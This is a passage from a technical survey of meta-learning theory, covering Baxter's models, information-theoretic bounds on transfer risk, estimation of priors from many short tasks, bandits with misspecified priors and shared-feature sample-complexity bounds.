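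Different parameters should also give different predictions, a condition that a network never satisfies exactly. Swapping two hidden units along with their output weights leaves the predictions unchanged. So does reversing the sign of all weights into and out of a unit, with the tanh function that Baxter uses. For ten hidden units there are 10! × 2¹⁰, or 3.7 billion, equivalent settings. Baxter's general theorem does not cover this case directly, so he extends it to networks with a separate argument. The equivalent settings are isolated points, so they can change the total loss by a constant but not the part that grows with log m.

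A network that is larger than necessary is a bigger problem for Baxter's formula, which then overestimates the loss. If no task uses a certain hidden unit, its 101 incoming weights can take any values without affecting a prediction. The equivalent settings form a continuous set, and the network effectively has fewer parameters than weights. In Sumio Watanabe's later theory of such models, the total loss still grows with log m, but more slowly than half the number of parameters would imply. A continuous hyperprior gives these cases probability zero, but engineers often make networks too large because they don't know the right size.

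Finally, the result for an unknown prior allows exceptions. For every m, the formula may fail for some true priors, and the theorem only guarantees that their hyperprior probability approaches zero as m grows. The set of exceptions can also change with m, so a particular prior is not guaranteed to stay outside it from some point on. Because the probability is computed under the learner's own hyperprior, the theorem offers little assurance if the learner considered the actual environment very unlikely.

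### Bounds for new tasks and small samples

Baxter's second result concerns multi-task learning, where the loss is measured on further examples of the training tasks. Jose, Park and Simeone (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Epistemic Uncertainty in Bayesian Meta-learning*, instead analyse the loss on a new task. Their learner has m examples of each of n training tasks and m examples of the new one, and m need not be large. They compare this learner with an ideal forecaster that knows the new task's true parameters. The difference in expected loss, which they call the minimum excess meta-risk, is the part of the transfer risk that more data could remove.

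Their bound uses mutual information. The mutual information I(A; B) is the average amount by which observing B reduces the entropy of A. If Z stands for the data of the training tasks and z for the m examples of the new task, then

excess risk ≤ I(π; Z)/(nm) + I(θ; z | π)/m.

The first term comes from not knowing the prior, and the second comes from not knowing the new task once the prior is known. The proof uses the fact that, on average, each further example provides less new information about θ than the one before, so the next example provides at most as much as the average of the first m. The same holds for the information that successive tasks provide about π.

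The bound holds for every n ≥ 1 and every m, including under priors that make the tasks similar without sharing any parameter exactly. Smoothness and uniquely determined parameters are needed only for the rates that Jose and colleagues derive from it. For fixed m, the first term shrinks like (log n)/n, and the second shrinks like (log m)/m. Even with unlimited training tasks, the excess risk therefore doesn't fall to zero, because the new task still has parameters of its own.

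This generality makes the bound loose. For an insect species with a known prior and 100 specimens, the exact excess risk is 0.0050 nats and the bound gives 0.027. In *Information-theoretic Analysis of Test Data Sensitivity in Uncertainty*, Futami and Iwata (2023) turn the inequality into an equality by subtracting the terms it leaves out. One of these terms measures how much each training task adds to the prediction of the new task's data when the other training tasks are already known. In a linear regression model where they could calculate every term, this one fell faster than the others as the number of tasks grew.

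Jose and colleagues tested how similar the tasks have to be for meta-learning to help. They generated regression tasks from small neural networks whose weights varied around a common centre, and gave the learner one example per task. When the variance of the weights was 0.01, more training tasks clearly reduced the excess risk, though not to zero. When the variance was 1, meta-learning was only marginally better than learning the new task alone.

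They also prove that the training tasks cannot raise the expected loss on a new task if the model is correct and the learner applies Bayes' rule exactly. The expected loss falls by the amount of information the training tasks provide about the new example beyond what the new task's own data provide, and mutual information is never negative. If transfer hurts on average, then either the model is wrong or the inference is approximate. A single unusual task can still do worse, as a true .400 hitter would among the 18 players.

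### Dependent examples and wrong hyperpriors

Baxter and Jose and colleagues both assume that the examples within a task are independent once its parameters are fixed. This does not fit a text, in which every word depends on the words before it. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*, treat each document as a task and drop the assumption. They show that the average loss of the ideal Bayesian learner, over all the predictions it makes while reading n documents of m words each, is exactly the sum of three terms:

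- the loss that remains even if the learner knows the parameters of every document;
- I(π; Z)/(nm), the cost of learning what the documents have in common;
- I(θ; z | π)/m, the cost of learning what is specific to each document.

The last two terms are the ones in Jose and colleagues' bound. They add up exactly here because the average covers the whole course of learning, not just the next example. Jeon and colleagues also give an upper bound for a new document that is shorter than the training documents.

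The terms depend on how precisely the learner has to know π. A rough description of π takes fewer nats but makes every forecast slightly worse. Let R(ε) be the length of the shortest description that makes forecasts worse by at most ε nats per example. Having to learn π then adds at most R(ε)/(nm) + ε nats of loss per example, for every ε, and at least the smaller of R(ε)/(nm) and ε. With the best choice of ε, the two bounds differ by no more than a factor of two. R(ε) takes the place of the local dimension in Baxter's first result, but it is defined at every precision and not only in the limit. The bounds also hold when different values of π give the same predictions, because the description need not distinguish between them.

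Their simplest example resembles the network with shared features. Every observation is one of q possible outcomes, and q numbers per task determine the probabilities. These numbers are combinations of r patterns that all tasks share. Apart from the irreducible part, the average loss is at most

(qr/2nm)(1 + log(1 + n/r)) + (r/2m)(1 + log(1 + 2m/r)).

Apart from the logarithms, this bound is Baxter's formula with a = r and b = qr, but it holds for any number of tasks and examples. An earlier bound by Nilesh Tripuraneni, Chi Jin and Michael Jordan for an almost identical problem had a first term r times larger.

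The bound always holds, but it is not always informative. With 100 outcomes, 10 patterns, 100 tasks and 10,000 examples per task, it is 0.0060 nats. The outcomes in this model are nearly equally likely, so a learner that ignored the data and gave each outcome a probability of 1% would lose only about 0.005 nats, which is less than the bound. With 100,000 examples per task, the bound falls to 0.0007 nats and becomes useful. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) gives a bound on R(ε) for this kind of model. By that bound, 960 nats are enough to describe the 1,000 shared numbers at a tolerance of 0.00005 nats, or about one nat per number. Spread over ten million examples, this is 0.0001 nats per example.

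Jeon and colleagues have no exceptional priors, but only because they average over them. They treat π as a random draw from the hyperprior, so their result is about the average environment, whereas Baxter's is about a particular one. An appendix partly closes this gap by allowing the learner to use the wrong hyperprior. If environments really come from p(π) and the learner uses p̃(π), its additional loss per example is at most

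D(p ‖ p̃)/(nm).

Suppose the learner considers a thousand candidate priors equally likely and one of them is true. If p puts all its probability on the true one, the divergence is log 1,000 = 6.9 nats. The learner can lose at most this much in total by not knowing which candidate is right, however many tasks and examples follow. For 100 tasks with 10,000 examples each, that is 0.000007 nats per example. Even a poor hyperprior therefore adds little loss per example when there are many examples. But if the hyperprior p̃ gives the true prior zero probability, the divergence is infinite and the bound does not limit the loss.

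All these results describe a learner that applies Bayes' rule exactly. For the example network with 100 tasks, such a learner would have to average over 2,110 weights, which it can only approximate in practice. Jeon and colleagues show that an approximate learner's additional loss equals the average divergence between the exact forecasts and its own. Jose and colleagues likewise add a term to the excess risk when the true environment lies outside the model. Neither group gives the size of its term for a particular approximation or wrong model.

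## Coins tossed a few times: what short tasks reveal about the prior

Baxter's formulas apply to a fixed number of tasks with many examples each, but often there are many tasks with few examples each. A school test may have a hundred thousand pupils but only ten questions, and an online shop has millions of customers who each buy a handful of things. With so many tasks, the learner can work out almost exactly how the data from a short task are distributed. But different priors can lead to the same distribution, and then the learner can't tell which prior is the true one, however many tasks it sees.

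### What the tosses leave open

Take an environment of coins. Each coin is a task, and its parameter θ is the probability that it lands heads. The learner tosses each of n coins m times. Under a prior p(θ | π), the probability that a coin shows s heads is

C(m, s) ∫ θˢ (1 − θ)ᵐ⁻ˢ p(θ | π) dθ,

where C(m, s) is the number of ways to choose s tosses out of m. Multiplying out the integrand gives no power of θ higher than m. The data therefore depend on the prior only through its first m moments, which are the averages of θ, θ², …, θᵐ over all coins. Even with infinitely many coins, the learner would know these m numbers and nothing else about the prior.

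With one toss per coin, the learner can learn only the average of θ, a coin's chance of landing heads. Suppose half the tosses land heads. Every coin might be fair, or half the coins might always land heads and the other half always tails. If a new coin is tossed once and lands heads, the chance of another head is 50% in the first case and 100% in the second. By Bayes' rule, this chance is the average of θ² divided by the average of θ, and single tosses don't determine the average of θ².

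Hierarchical Bayes doesn't solve this problem. A learner that starts by giving each of the two priors a probability of 50% will still give each 50% after a million coins. After one head, it will give a second head a probability of 75%, a figure that comes entirely from its hyperprior.

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) points out that a second toss of each training coin shows how much θ, the probability of heads, varies across coins. If a quarter of the coins land heads twice, a quarter tails twice and half once each way, the average of θ² is 1/4. This equals the square of the average of θ, so the variance of θ is zero and practically every coin must be fair. The learner should then expect a new coin to be fair even if it has just landed heads twice.

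Other ambiguities take more tosses to resolve. The three priors below are all symmetric, with a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 1/4. Their first three moments therefore agree, so three tosses per coin cannot distinguish them.

| Prior | Chance of heads after 1 head | After 2 heads | After 3 heads | After 10 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the coins have θ = 0.25, half θ = 0.75 | 62.5% | 70% | 73.2% | 75.0% |
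| An eighth always land heads, an eighth always tails, the rest are fair | 62.5% | 70% | 78.6% | 99.7% |
| Dome-shaped density, Beta(1.5, 1.5) | 62.5% | 70% | 75.0% | 88.5% |

The forecasts agree as long as they depend only on the first three moments. In general, predicting a new coin's next toss after k tosses requires the prior's first k + 1 moments, so the training coins need at least k + 1 tosses each. An unlimited number of short tasks is therefore enough to learn a prior for new tasks of the same length, counting the toss to be predicted, but may not be enough for longer ones.

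### How accurately the prior can be estimated

The psychologist Frederic Lord studied this problem in the 1960s, with pupils as the coins and test questions as the tosses. Recent work measures the error of an estimated prior by the earth mover's distance, the average distance probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, illustrate why this is sensible. If every coin is fair, an estimate that puts every coin at 0.45 is off by 0.05, and one that puts half the coins at 0 and half at 1 is off by 0.5. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true prior is infinite for both.

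The obvious estimate of the prior treats each coin's share of heads as its θ. But chance spreads the shares out more than the θs themselves, just as it spread out the early batting averages. For fair coins tossed ten times each, this estimate is off by 0.12 no matter how many coins there are. In general, its error shrinks only as 1/√m, where m is the number of tosses per coin.

Tian and colleagues estimate the moments instead. For the second moment, they compute the fraction of all pairs of tosses of a coin in which both landed heads. A coin with three heads in five tosses has 10 pairs, of which 3 are all heads, so it contributes 0.3. The average over all coins is an unbiased estimate, and the same works for triples and so on up to m. A linear program then finds a distribution on a fine grid whose moments are as close as possible to the estimates. With high probability its error is at most

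3.14/m + a term of order 3ᵐ m log m / √n.

The first part remains even with infinitely many coins. Tian and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee an expected error below 1/(4m), because some pairs of priors have the same first m moments but lie at least 1/(2m) apart. Any estimate must be at least 1/(4m) away from one of the priors in such a pair.

So the error can fall like 1/m instead of 1/√m, but the guarantee is very loose for realistic numbers. At m = 10, the first part alone is 0.31. The exact formula requires about 600 trillion coins for the second part to fall below 0.1 with 95% confidence.

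The method does much better in practice. Tian and colleagues applied it to 25,156 airline flights, treating each flight number as a coin that lands heads when the flight leaves at least 15 minutes late. Each flight had at least 50 records, so they could calculate the distribution of delay rates almost directly. The method recovered this distribution very closely from only 6 or 10 records per flight.

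Their other datasets don't allow such a check. For dog litters of at least ten puppies, they estimated the average probability of a male at 0.497 and the average of its square at 0.249, and concluded that the litters were indistinguishable from tosses of a fair coin. But these rounded figures are consistent with a standard deviation of four or five percentage points in that probability between litters. For US presidential elections, they treated 3,116 counties as coins and eight elections as tosses. The model assumes that counties vote independently, but a national landslide shifts many of them at once.

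Vinayak and colleagues analyse a simpler method, which picks, from all distributions on [0, 1], the prior that makes the observed numbers of heads most probable. This is empirical Bayes without any assumption about the prior's shape. When m is at most a small multiple of log n, the method's error shrinks like 1/m. For longer tasks, up to about n^(2/9) tosses, it shrinks like 1/√(m log n). No method can improve on either rate by more than a constant factor. For a million coins, and ignoring constants, the second range runs from about 14 to 22 tosses, though Vinayak and colleagues conjecture that it extends to about 10,000. In this range, squaring the number of coins reduces the error by only 29%.

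If the learner knows the prior's shape, it needs far fewer tosses. A Beta prior has two parameters, which the first two moments determine, so two tosses per coin are enough. But a learner that assumes a Beta prior infers Beta(1.5, 1.5) in all three environments in the table. That prior fits the training data perfectly in each case, at two or three tosses per coin, yet its prediction after ten heads can be wrong by 13 percentage points.

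### Identifying a prior over concepts

In classification, a concept is a rule that labels every input yes or no, and each task is to learn one concept from a known class. A class shatters a set of inputs if it contains a concept for every possible labelling of them. Its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, suppose each concept labels points yes inside some interval of the line and no outside it. Intervals can label two points in all four ways, but they cannot label three points yes-no-yes, so their VC dimension is 2.

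One example per task leaves the same kind of ambiguity as one toss per coin. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1. In one environment, half the tasks have the label yes for every input and half have the label no for every input. In another, half have the label yes only for inputs below 0.5 and half only for inputs of 0.5 or above. One example per task can't distinguish these environments, because in both of them each input has the label yes in half the tasks. They differ in how labels within a task are related, since a task with the label yes at 0.25 has the label yes at 0.75 in the first environment and no in the second.

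Liu Yang, Steve Hanneke and Jaime Carbonell proved in *Identifiability of Priors from Bounded Sample Sizes with Applications to Transfer Learning* (2011) that d examples per task always determine the prior, where d is the VC dimension. The labels must be free of noise, and all tasks must share the same distribution of inputs. The proof starts from the fact that no set of d + 1 points can have every labelling. For intervals and three points in order, yes-no-yes has probability zero, so

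P(yes-yes-yes) = P(both outer points are yes).

The right-hand side involves only two points, so the learner can estimate it from tasks with two examples. By changing one label at a time, the learner obtains the probabilities of the other labellings of three points, then of four points, and eventually of entire concepts.

Fewer than d examples per task are not always enough to identify the prior. Suppose the class shatters d points. In one environment all 2ᵈ labellings of those points are equally likely, and in another the labellings are equally likely among those with an even number of yes labels. In both environments, any d − 1 of the labels look like independent tosses of a fair coin. Coins have no such threshold, because every toss is noisy and each additional toss reveals another moment of the prior.

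The theorem leaves open how many tasks are necessary. Yang, Hanneke and Carbonell (2015), in *Bounds on the Minimax Rate for Estimating a Prior*, study priors whose density changes smoothly from one concept to similar ones. They measure error by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With d examples per task and the smoothest densities they consider, they prove that some method has a worst-case error of at most about

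n^(−1/(2(d + 2)(2d + 3))),

while for some classes no method can do better than about n^(−1/(2(d + 1))). For d = 2 the exponents are 1/56 and 1/6. To halve the error, a learner would need at least 64 times as many tasks in the difficult cases, but the general guarantee requires 2⁵⁶ times as many, about 72 quadrillion. If it could observe the concepts directly, 16 times as many would do. Yang and colleagues leave the gap between the bounds open.

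Even so, the learner can benefit from an estimated prior. Yang and colleagues consider an online travel agency that questions each customer before recommending a package. They extend the identifiability result to numerical valuations and have the agency ask each customer d random questions to learn the distribution of preferences. In the long run, the agency asks on average at most d more questions per customer than one that knows the distribution from the start and is allowed only a quarter of the error.

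### New tasks unlike any training task

Lucas, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical bounds on estimation error for meta-learning*, derive lower bounds on the worst-case error on a new task. They consider J possible tasks whose parameters lie at least 2δ apart. The learner receives m examples of each of n tasks and k examples of a new one that is not among them. If no two tasks have a Kullback–Leibler divergence of more than α per example, the worst-case expected squared error is at least

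δ² × [1 − (1 + α(k + nm/(J − 1))) / log₂ J].

With 1,024 possible tasks, one example of the new task counts as much in the bound as 1,023 training examples. This is because the bound would hold even for a learner that had a complete list of the possible tasks, and training data would help that learner only by ruling out tasks that the new one could be. If the learner has unlimited data on 512 of the 1,024 tasks but none on the new one, a sharper version of the bound still gives an error of at least 0.8δ².

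Lucas and colleagues apply their bound to a hierarchical linear model, in which each task's d regression coefficients are normally distributed around a common centre. The number of training examples in the bound then scales like 2ᵈ. They acknowledge that their bounds may be too pessimistic because the bounds assume only a weak relation between tasks. Their upper bound for the same model, however, shows that more training data can greatly improve the estimate from a few examples if the new task's data are much noisier than the differences between tasks, as happened with the batting averages.

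### The cost of a wrong prior

An inaccurate prior matters only if it leads to worse decisions. In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) calculate how much worse the decisions are in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses one of several actions and sees only the reward of the action it chose. Recommending articles to a new visitor on a news site is one example. Their main example of a learner is one that uses Thompson sampling, which means it draws a value for each action's average reward from its posterior and takes the action with the highest value.

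Let ε be the total variation distance between the true prior and the learner's. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1, the wrong prior costs at most 2m²ε in expected reward over a task of m steps. The proof has three steps:

1. The posteriors from the two priors differ by at most 2ε on average at each step.
2. The wrong prior therefore leads to a different choice somewhere in the task with probability at most 2mε.
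3. A different choice can cost at most the whole reward of the task, which is m.

For ten steps and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2 out of a possible 10. From 50 steps on, it is useless because it is at least as large as the total reward. In long tasks, the learner's data usually correct a poor prior, provided that the prior gives the truth some probability. But for short tasks with many more actions than steps, Simchowitz and colleagues construct priors for which the loss grows like m²ε.

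They also show how many training tasks are enough to learn the prior. For yes/no rewards and independent Beta priors, the learner has to try an action twice in the same task, for the same reason as with the coins. The number of tasks needed for this guarantee then grows like 1/ε². Combined with the bound on lost reward, this means that doubling the length of each task requires 16 times as many training tasks for the same guarantee.

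This approach sets aside some tasks for exploration and then fixes the prior. In *No Regrets for Learning the Prior in Bandits*, Basu (2021) instead updates a hyperposterior after every task and averages over it to get the next prior. Over n tasks of m steps, not knowing the prior adds total regret of at most order √(nm), ignoring logarithms. An earlier method by Branislav Kveton and colleagues, which draws a single prior from the hyperposterior for each task, had a bound of order m√n. For 10,000 tasks of 100 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound per task is 0.1 for Basu's method and 1 for the earlier one.

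Basu's formulas for normal rewards also show why longer tasks cannot replace more tasks. If an action's average reward has variance t² between tasks and single rewards have variance s², a task in which the learner tries the action r times counts towards the estimate of the prior mean with weight

1/(t² + s²/r).

However large r becomes, the weight never exceeds 1/t², the value of observing the task's parameter directly.

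### Priors outside the family

These guarantees assume, as Baxter does, that the true prior belongs to the family of priors the learner considers. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a case where it does not. Six actions were split into two groups, and the average rewards within each group were highly correlated. One learner estimated the means of the prior but treated the actions as independent. It soon did better than a learner with a fixed wrong prior, but levelled off well below the performance possible with the true prior. A learner that also estimated the correlations came close to that performance after 5,000 exploratory tasks.

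The harm can be greater if the learned prior excludes tasks that occur. Suppose 1% of coins have two heads and the rest are fair, but the learned prior assigns probability 1 to fair coins. The total variation distance between this prior and the true one is only 0.01, and the average loss from the mistake is about 0.007 nats per toss. But on a two-headed coin, the learner always predicts heads with probability 0.5 and loses 0.69 nats per toss, or 69 nats over 100 tosses. If the prior had given two-headed coins a probability of just 0.1%, the learner would have lost at most 6.9 nats in total on such a coin, and after ten heads it would have assigned a probability slightly above 50% to the coin being two-headed.

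If 1% of coins have two heads, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 100 training coins includes none of them. Empirical Bayes then wrongly estimates the share of two-headed coins as zero, even if the learner tosses each coin often enough to be certain that it is fair. Hierarchical Bayes with a flat hyperprior on that share still gives the next coin a 1/102 probability of having two heads.

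## Baxter's second model: choosing a hypothesis space

Baxter's Bayesian model assumes that the true prior belongs to the learner's family of priors. *Learning Model Bias* (Baxter, 1995) had already outlined a model without this assumption, and the complete theory followed in 2000. In this model, the learner chooses a hypothesis space instead of a prior. The guarantee holds for every environment, but the numbers in it are enormous.

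### How to score a hypothesis space

The learner starts with a family of hypothesis spaces, each a set of functions from inputs to labels. In the toy problem with three yes/no attributes, the family could contain three spaces. The first consists of the four labellings that depend only on the first attribute: always yes, always no, equal to the attribute, and opposite to it. The other two contain the corresponding labellings for the second and third attributes. Choosing a space means deciding which attribute matters in this environment.

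The score of a space H is the lowest error it allows on a task, averaged over the environment:

score(H) = average over tasks P of [lowest error on P of any h in H].

Suppose the label equals the first attribute in half the tasks and its opposite in the other half, and all eight inputs are equally likely. The first space scores 0 because it contains a perfect solution to every task. The other two score 0.5 because the second and third attributes are independent of the label.

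A hypothesis space only determines which hypotheses the learner may use, while a prior also gives their probabilities. If the label equalled the first attribute in 99% of tasks, a learner with the right prior could predict well before receiving any examples of a new task. The scores of the three spaces would not change, and a learner given only the best space would still have to learn which of that space's four labellings applied.

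The score also differs from the transfer risk because it is defined as if the learner will find the best hypothesis in the space. Enlarging a space never worsens its score, so the set of all functions always scores best, although it provides no bias. According to Baxter, the spaces in the family must therefore be smaller than the set of all functions, but at least one must contain good solutions to most tasks.

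The learner does not know the environment, so it has to estimate the score. For each of the n training tasks, it finds the lowest error that any hypothesis in H makes on the m examples, then averages these errors. Baxter's main theorem gives conditions under which the estimate is reliable for every space in the family at once. The theorem can hold for every environment because it doesn't guarantee that any of the spaces is good. If the family is unsuitable, even the best space will have large errors on the training data, so the learner can detect the problem. The theorem still assumes that the training tasks and new tasks are independent draws from the same environment.

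### Too few tasks, or too few examples of each

An unrepresentative sample of tasks can mislead the learner. Suppose the label depends on the second attribute in 10% of tasks and on the first in the rest. The first space then has a true score of 0.05, but there is a 12% chance that it perfectly solves every task in a sample of 20. More examples of those 20 tasks would not reveal the problem.

Too few examples per task cause a different error, because a bad space can fit a few examples by luck. With one example per task, all three toy spaces fit every task perfectly. With two examples, the second space fails only if the inputs have the same second attribute but different labels. In the original environment, where only the first attribute matters, this happens in a quarter of tasks. The estimated score of the second space is then about 0.125, although its true score is 0.5. Adding more tasks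 does not bring the estimate closer to the true score.

The theorem therefore has one condition on n and another on m. Both depend on how many different candidates the learner must evaluate. A family usually contains infinitely many spaces, but many of them are almost interchangeable, so Baxter counts them with covering numbers. A covering number is the smallest number of reference points such that every member of a set lies within a distance ε of one of them. With ε = 0.1, five points cover the numbers from 0 to 1: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Covering pairs of such numbers takes 25 points if each number has to be within 0.1, and covering sets of W parameters takes 5ᵂ, so the logarithm of the covering number grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

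Baxter uses two versions of the covering number. C\*(ε) counts hypothesis spaces, where two spaces are close if they allow similar errors on most tasks. Cₙ(ε) counts combinations of n hypotheses from a single space, one for each task, where two combinations are close if their average losses are similar. Each is the largest covering number over all possible distributions, so the learner can calculate it without knowing the environment.

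For losses between 0 and 1, the conditions are

n ≥ (256/ε²) ln(8 C\*(ε/32)/δ),

m ≥ the larger of (256/(nε²)) ln(8 Cₙ(ε/32)/δ) and 64/ε².

If both hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true score of every space in the family exceeds its estimate by at most ε. The capacities appear inside a logarithm because the chance of a large error grows at most in proportion to the number of candidates but shrinks exponentially with the amount of data.

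### What a bound of 130,000 tasks means

For a tolerance of ε = 0.1, a confidence of 95% and a capacity of 1 (the smallest possible), the theorem requires 25,600 × ln 160, or about 130,000, tasks and at least 6,400 examples of each. That is more than 800 million examples for a family whose spaces are all practically the same, so the learner has nothing to choose between.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives the same accuracy with 150 tasks for a single space whose lowest error on each task is known exactly. The theorem requires almost 900 times as many tasks. For the example network with 1,010 shared weights and 11 output weights per task, it requires about 300 million tasks with 3.2 million examples each, even if the unspecified constants in Baxter's capacity bounds are only 1.

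These numbers are sufficient in the worst case, but the theorem does not imply that a learner needs them. It shows that a finite amount of data is enough in every environment, provided the capacities are finite, and how that amount grows. For example, halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the number of tasks, or doubles it if some space fits all the training data perfectly. Baxter tried to prove that the number of tasks must grow with the number of shared weights, but did not succeed.

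Baxter and Bartlett's experiment, with 400 Japanese characters for training and 2,600 new ones, suggests that far fewer tasks can be enough. They used nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a new image the label of the closest labelled image. If the tasks share the same distribution of images and differ only in their labels, the best distance measure for this purpose is roughly one that places two images close together when most tasks in the environment give them the same label.

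Baxter and Bartlett trained a neural network to compute this distance. Its features had several hundred thousand parameters, for which the theorem would require tens of billions of tasks. In his 2000 paper, Baxter describes the features as good enough for the new characters, but he gives no error rate and does not compare them with an ordinary distance between images. The experiment is good evidence that the bound is loose, but it does not show how much the learned distance helped.

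The guarantee also applies to the average over tasks. If the chosen space has a score of 0.15, its best hypothesis could still have an error of 0.5 on up to 30% of new tasks.

### Shared features and the a + b/n bound

In a network with shared features, every setting of the b shared weights defines a hypothesis space, which contains all the functions that the *a* output weights can compute from those features. The logarithm of C\* is then at most proportional to b, and that of Cₙ to na + b. For a fixed accuracy, the conditions become

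n = O(b) and m = O(a + b/n),

where O(·) means "at most a constant times". Once the learner has chosen the features, a new task needs only O(a) examples. If the learner only wants to do well on the n training tasks, the condition on n disappears and the one on m stays the same.

These are the same *a* and *b* as in the Bayesian cost formula. For the example network, learning 100 tasks together reduces the bound on m by a factor of 1,021/21.1, or about 48, and no number of tasks can reduce it by more than a factor of 93.

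Baxter tested the prediction in 1995 on ten-bit inputs containing between one and four ones. Each task was a yes/no function that depended only on the number of ones. There are 14 such functions, not counting the two constant functions. As the number of tasks grew, the network needed fewer examples of each. A network trained on a single task with 131 examples solved that task perfectly, but its features did not separate inputs with two, three and four ones. With 13 tasks and 31 examples of each, the features grouped the inputs perfectly by their number of ones. The environment is very small, though. Thirteen random draws from the 14 functions include about nine different functions on average, so few were left to serve as new tasks.

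An upper bound on m, the number of examples per task, cannot prove that learning tasks together is better, so Baxter also proved a lower bound, for networks whose units output only +1 or −1. The bound depends on a quantity d(n), defined using a table of nm inputs with one row per task. It is the largest m for which the family can produce every possible labelling of some such table, taking the hypotheses for each labelling from a single space. For n = 1 this is the VC dimension of all the spaces combined. With fewer than about d(n)/(616ε²) examples per task, every learning algorithm has some set of n tasks on which its average error may exceed the best achievable by more than ε. For these networks d(n) is proportional to a + b/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the upper and lower bounds have the same form.

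At ε = 0.01, the number of examples that Baxter proves sufficient is still more than 800,000 times the number he proves necessary. The lower bound applies only to performance on the training tasks, so it doesn't establish how many tasks a learner needs to choose features for new ones.

### Random tasks and diverse tasks

Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, analysed shared features for both multi-task learning and learning to learn. For linear classifiers, they worked out when sharing is better than separate learning, depending on the number of tasks, the sample size and the dimension of the data. Their bound for a new task with m₀ examples has the form

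1/√n + 1/√m₀,

leaving out factors for the complexity of the features and output functions. The number m of examples per training task does not appear in the first term, so the bound on the cost of learning the features falls only if the learner sees more tasks.

This is unavoidable if we assume only that the tasks are drawn at random. Suppose one feature suits 52% of tasks, another suits the remaining 48%, and the learner can keep only one. In a sample of 100 tasks, there is a 31% chance that the second feature suits most of them. The learner will then probably keep the wrong feature, even if it has unlimited examples of all 100 tasks.

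Many applications have few training tasks but a great deal of data on each. To cover them, Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, replace the random draw with an assumption about diversity. Their bound on the excess error on a new task is, up to constants and logarithms,

(1/ν) √((a + b/n)/m) + √(a/m₀),

where *a* and *b* now measure the complexity of the output functions and the features. Baxter's a + b/n appears again in the first term. Four times as many examples of each training task now halve that term, even if the number of tasks stays the same.

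The number ν measures how well the training tasks cover the features. Suppose there are two features and every training task uses only the first. The data then contain no information about the second, ν is zero, and the bound guarantees nothing for a new task that uses the second feature. If 99 tasks use the first feature and one uses the second, ν is positive but small. Since ν depends on the true features, a learner cannot calculate it directly from its data.

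Tripuraneni and colleagues also assume that all tasks have the same input distribution and that one set of features in the learner's class is exactly right for all of them. This rules out the example with 52% and 48%. Their constants are large too, with a leading factor of 4,096 in the bound for the training phase.

### Learning features from a few examples per task

Baxter's theorem requires enough examples of each task to judge how well a space can solve it, but the toy problem suggests that a learner may need far fewer. If only the first attribute matters, two examples per task are enough to choose the right space, because a quarter of all pairs contradict each wrong space and none contradict the right one. The learner can therefore find the right space without being able to solve the training tasks.

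Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues (2023) prove a general result of this kind in *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task*. Each input is a list of d numbers, and the learner has to find k linear features of those numbers. Each task labels an input yes if a weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold. They assume that some single set of k features lets every task be labelled without error. The inputs may follow any distribution, which can differ between tasks.

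Learning the features is impossible in general with k + 1 examples per task, because for any k + 1 labelled points, apart from special arrangements, there is an output function that fits them. It becomes possible with k + 2, because if no output function fits a large dataset, then the dataset contains k + 2 points that no output function fits. Bad features therefore produce some small training sets that no output function can fit, and the learner chooses the features for which this happens least often.

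Such contradictions can be very rare. If the best output function for some bad features has an error of ε, a random set of k + 2 examples may contain a contradiction with a probability of only about εᵏ⁺². The number of tasks in the bound is accordingly

dk² × O(ln(1/ε)/ε)ᵏ⁺².

For 100 inputs, 10 features and an error of 0.1, the bound is around 10¹⁶ tasks with 12 examples each, ignoring constants and logarithms. With about k/ε² examples per task (1,000 here), it falls to around 10⁸ tasks. It falls further, to O(d) tasks, if the learner may keep all its training data and relearn the old tasks together with each new one.

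Aliakbarpour and colleagues do not need to assume that the training tasks are diverse. They average the error over the environment that the training tasks came from, so a feature that hardly any training task uses is likely to matter for few new tasks. Learning a new task still takes about k/ε² examples once the features are known.

They also show that, for linear features, multi-task learning has a threshold that a + b/n does not show. If there are no more tasks than features, learning n tasks together takes as much data in the worst case as learning them separately. With 10 features and 10 tasks, each task can have its own feature, so assuming that the tasks share features does not restrict the solutions until an eleventh task is added.

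### The no-free-lunch theorem for multi-task learning

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, show that a learner may be unable to use data from other tasks if it does not know which tasks are informative, even when the same classifier is the best in its class for every task. In their setting, the tasks differ in how noisy their labels are and in which inputs are common, and the goal is a low error on one target task.

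The transfer exponent ρ describes how useful a training task is for learning the target. A task with m examples is worth about m^(1/ρ) target examples, so 10,000 examples are worth 10,000 if ρ = 1 but only 100 if ρ = 2. A second parameter, β, describes label noise. At β = 1, every label is correct with a probability clearly above one half, while lower values allow labels that are nearly random.

Suppose β is below 1, m is less than 2/β − 1, and the number of tasks is large enough. Then for every learner that has only the data, Hanneke and Kpotufe construct tasks on which its error is no better, up to a constant factor, than the rate achievable from the target's examples alone. With no target examples, the error does not fall at all. In the same setting, a learner that also knows how the tasks rank by transfer exponent can make its error arbitrarily small, given enough tasks.

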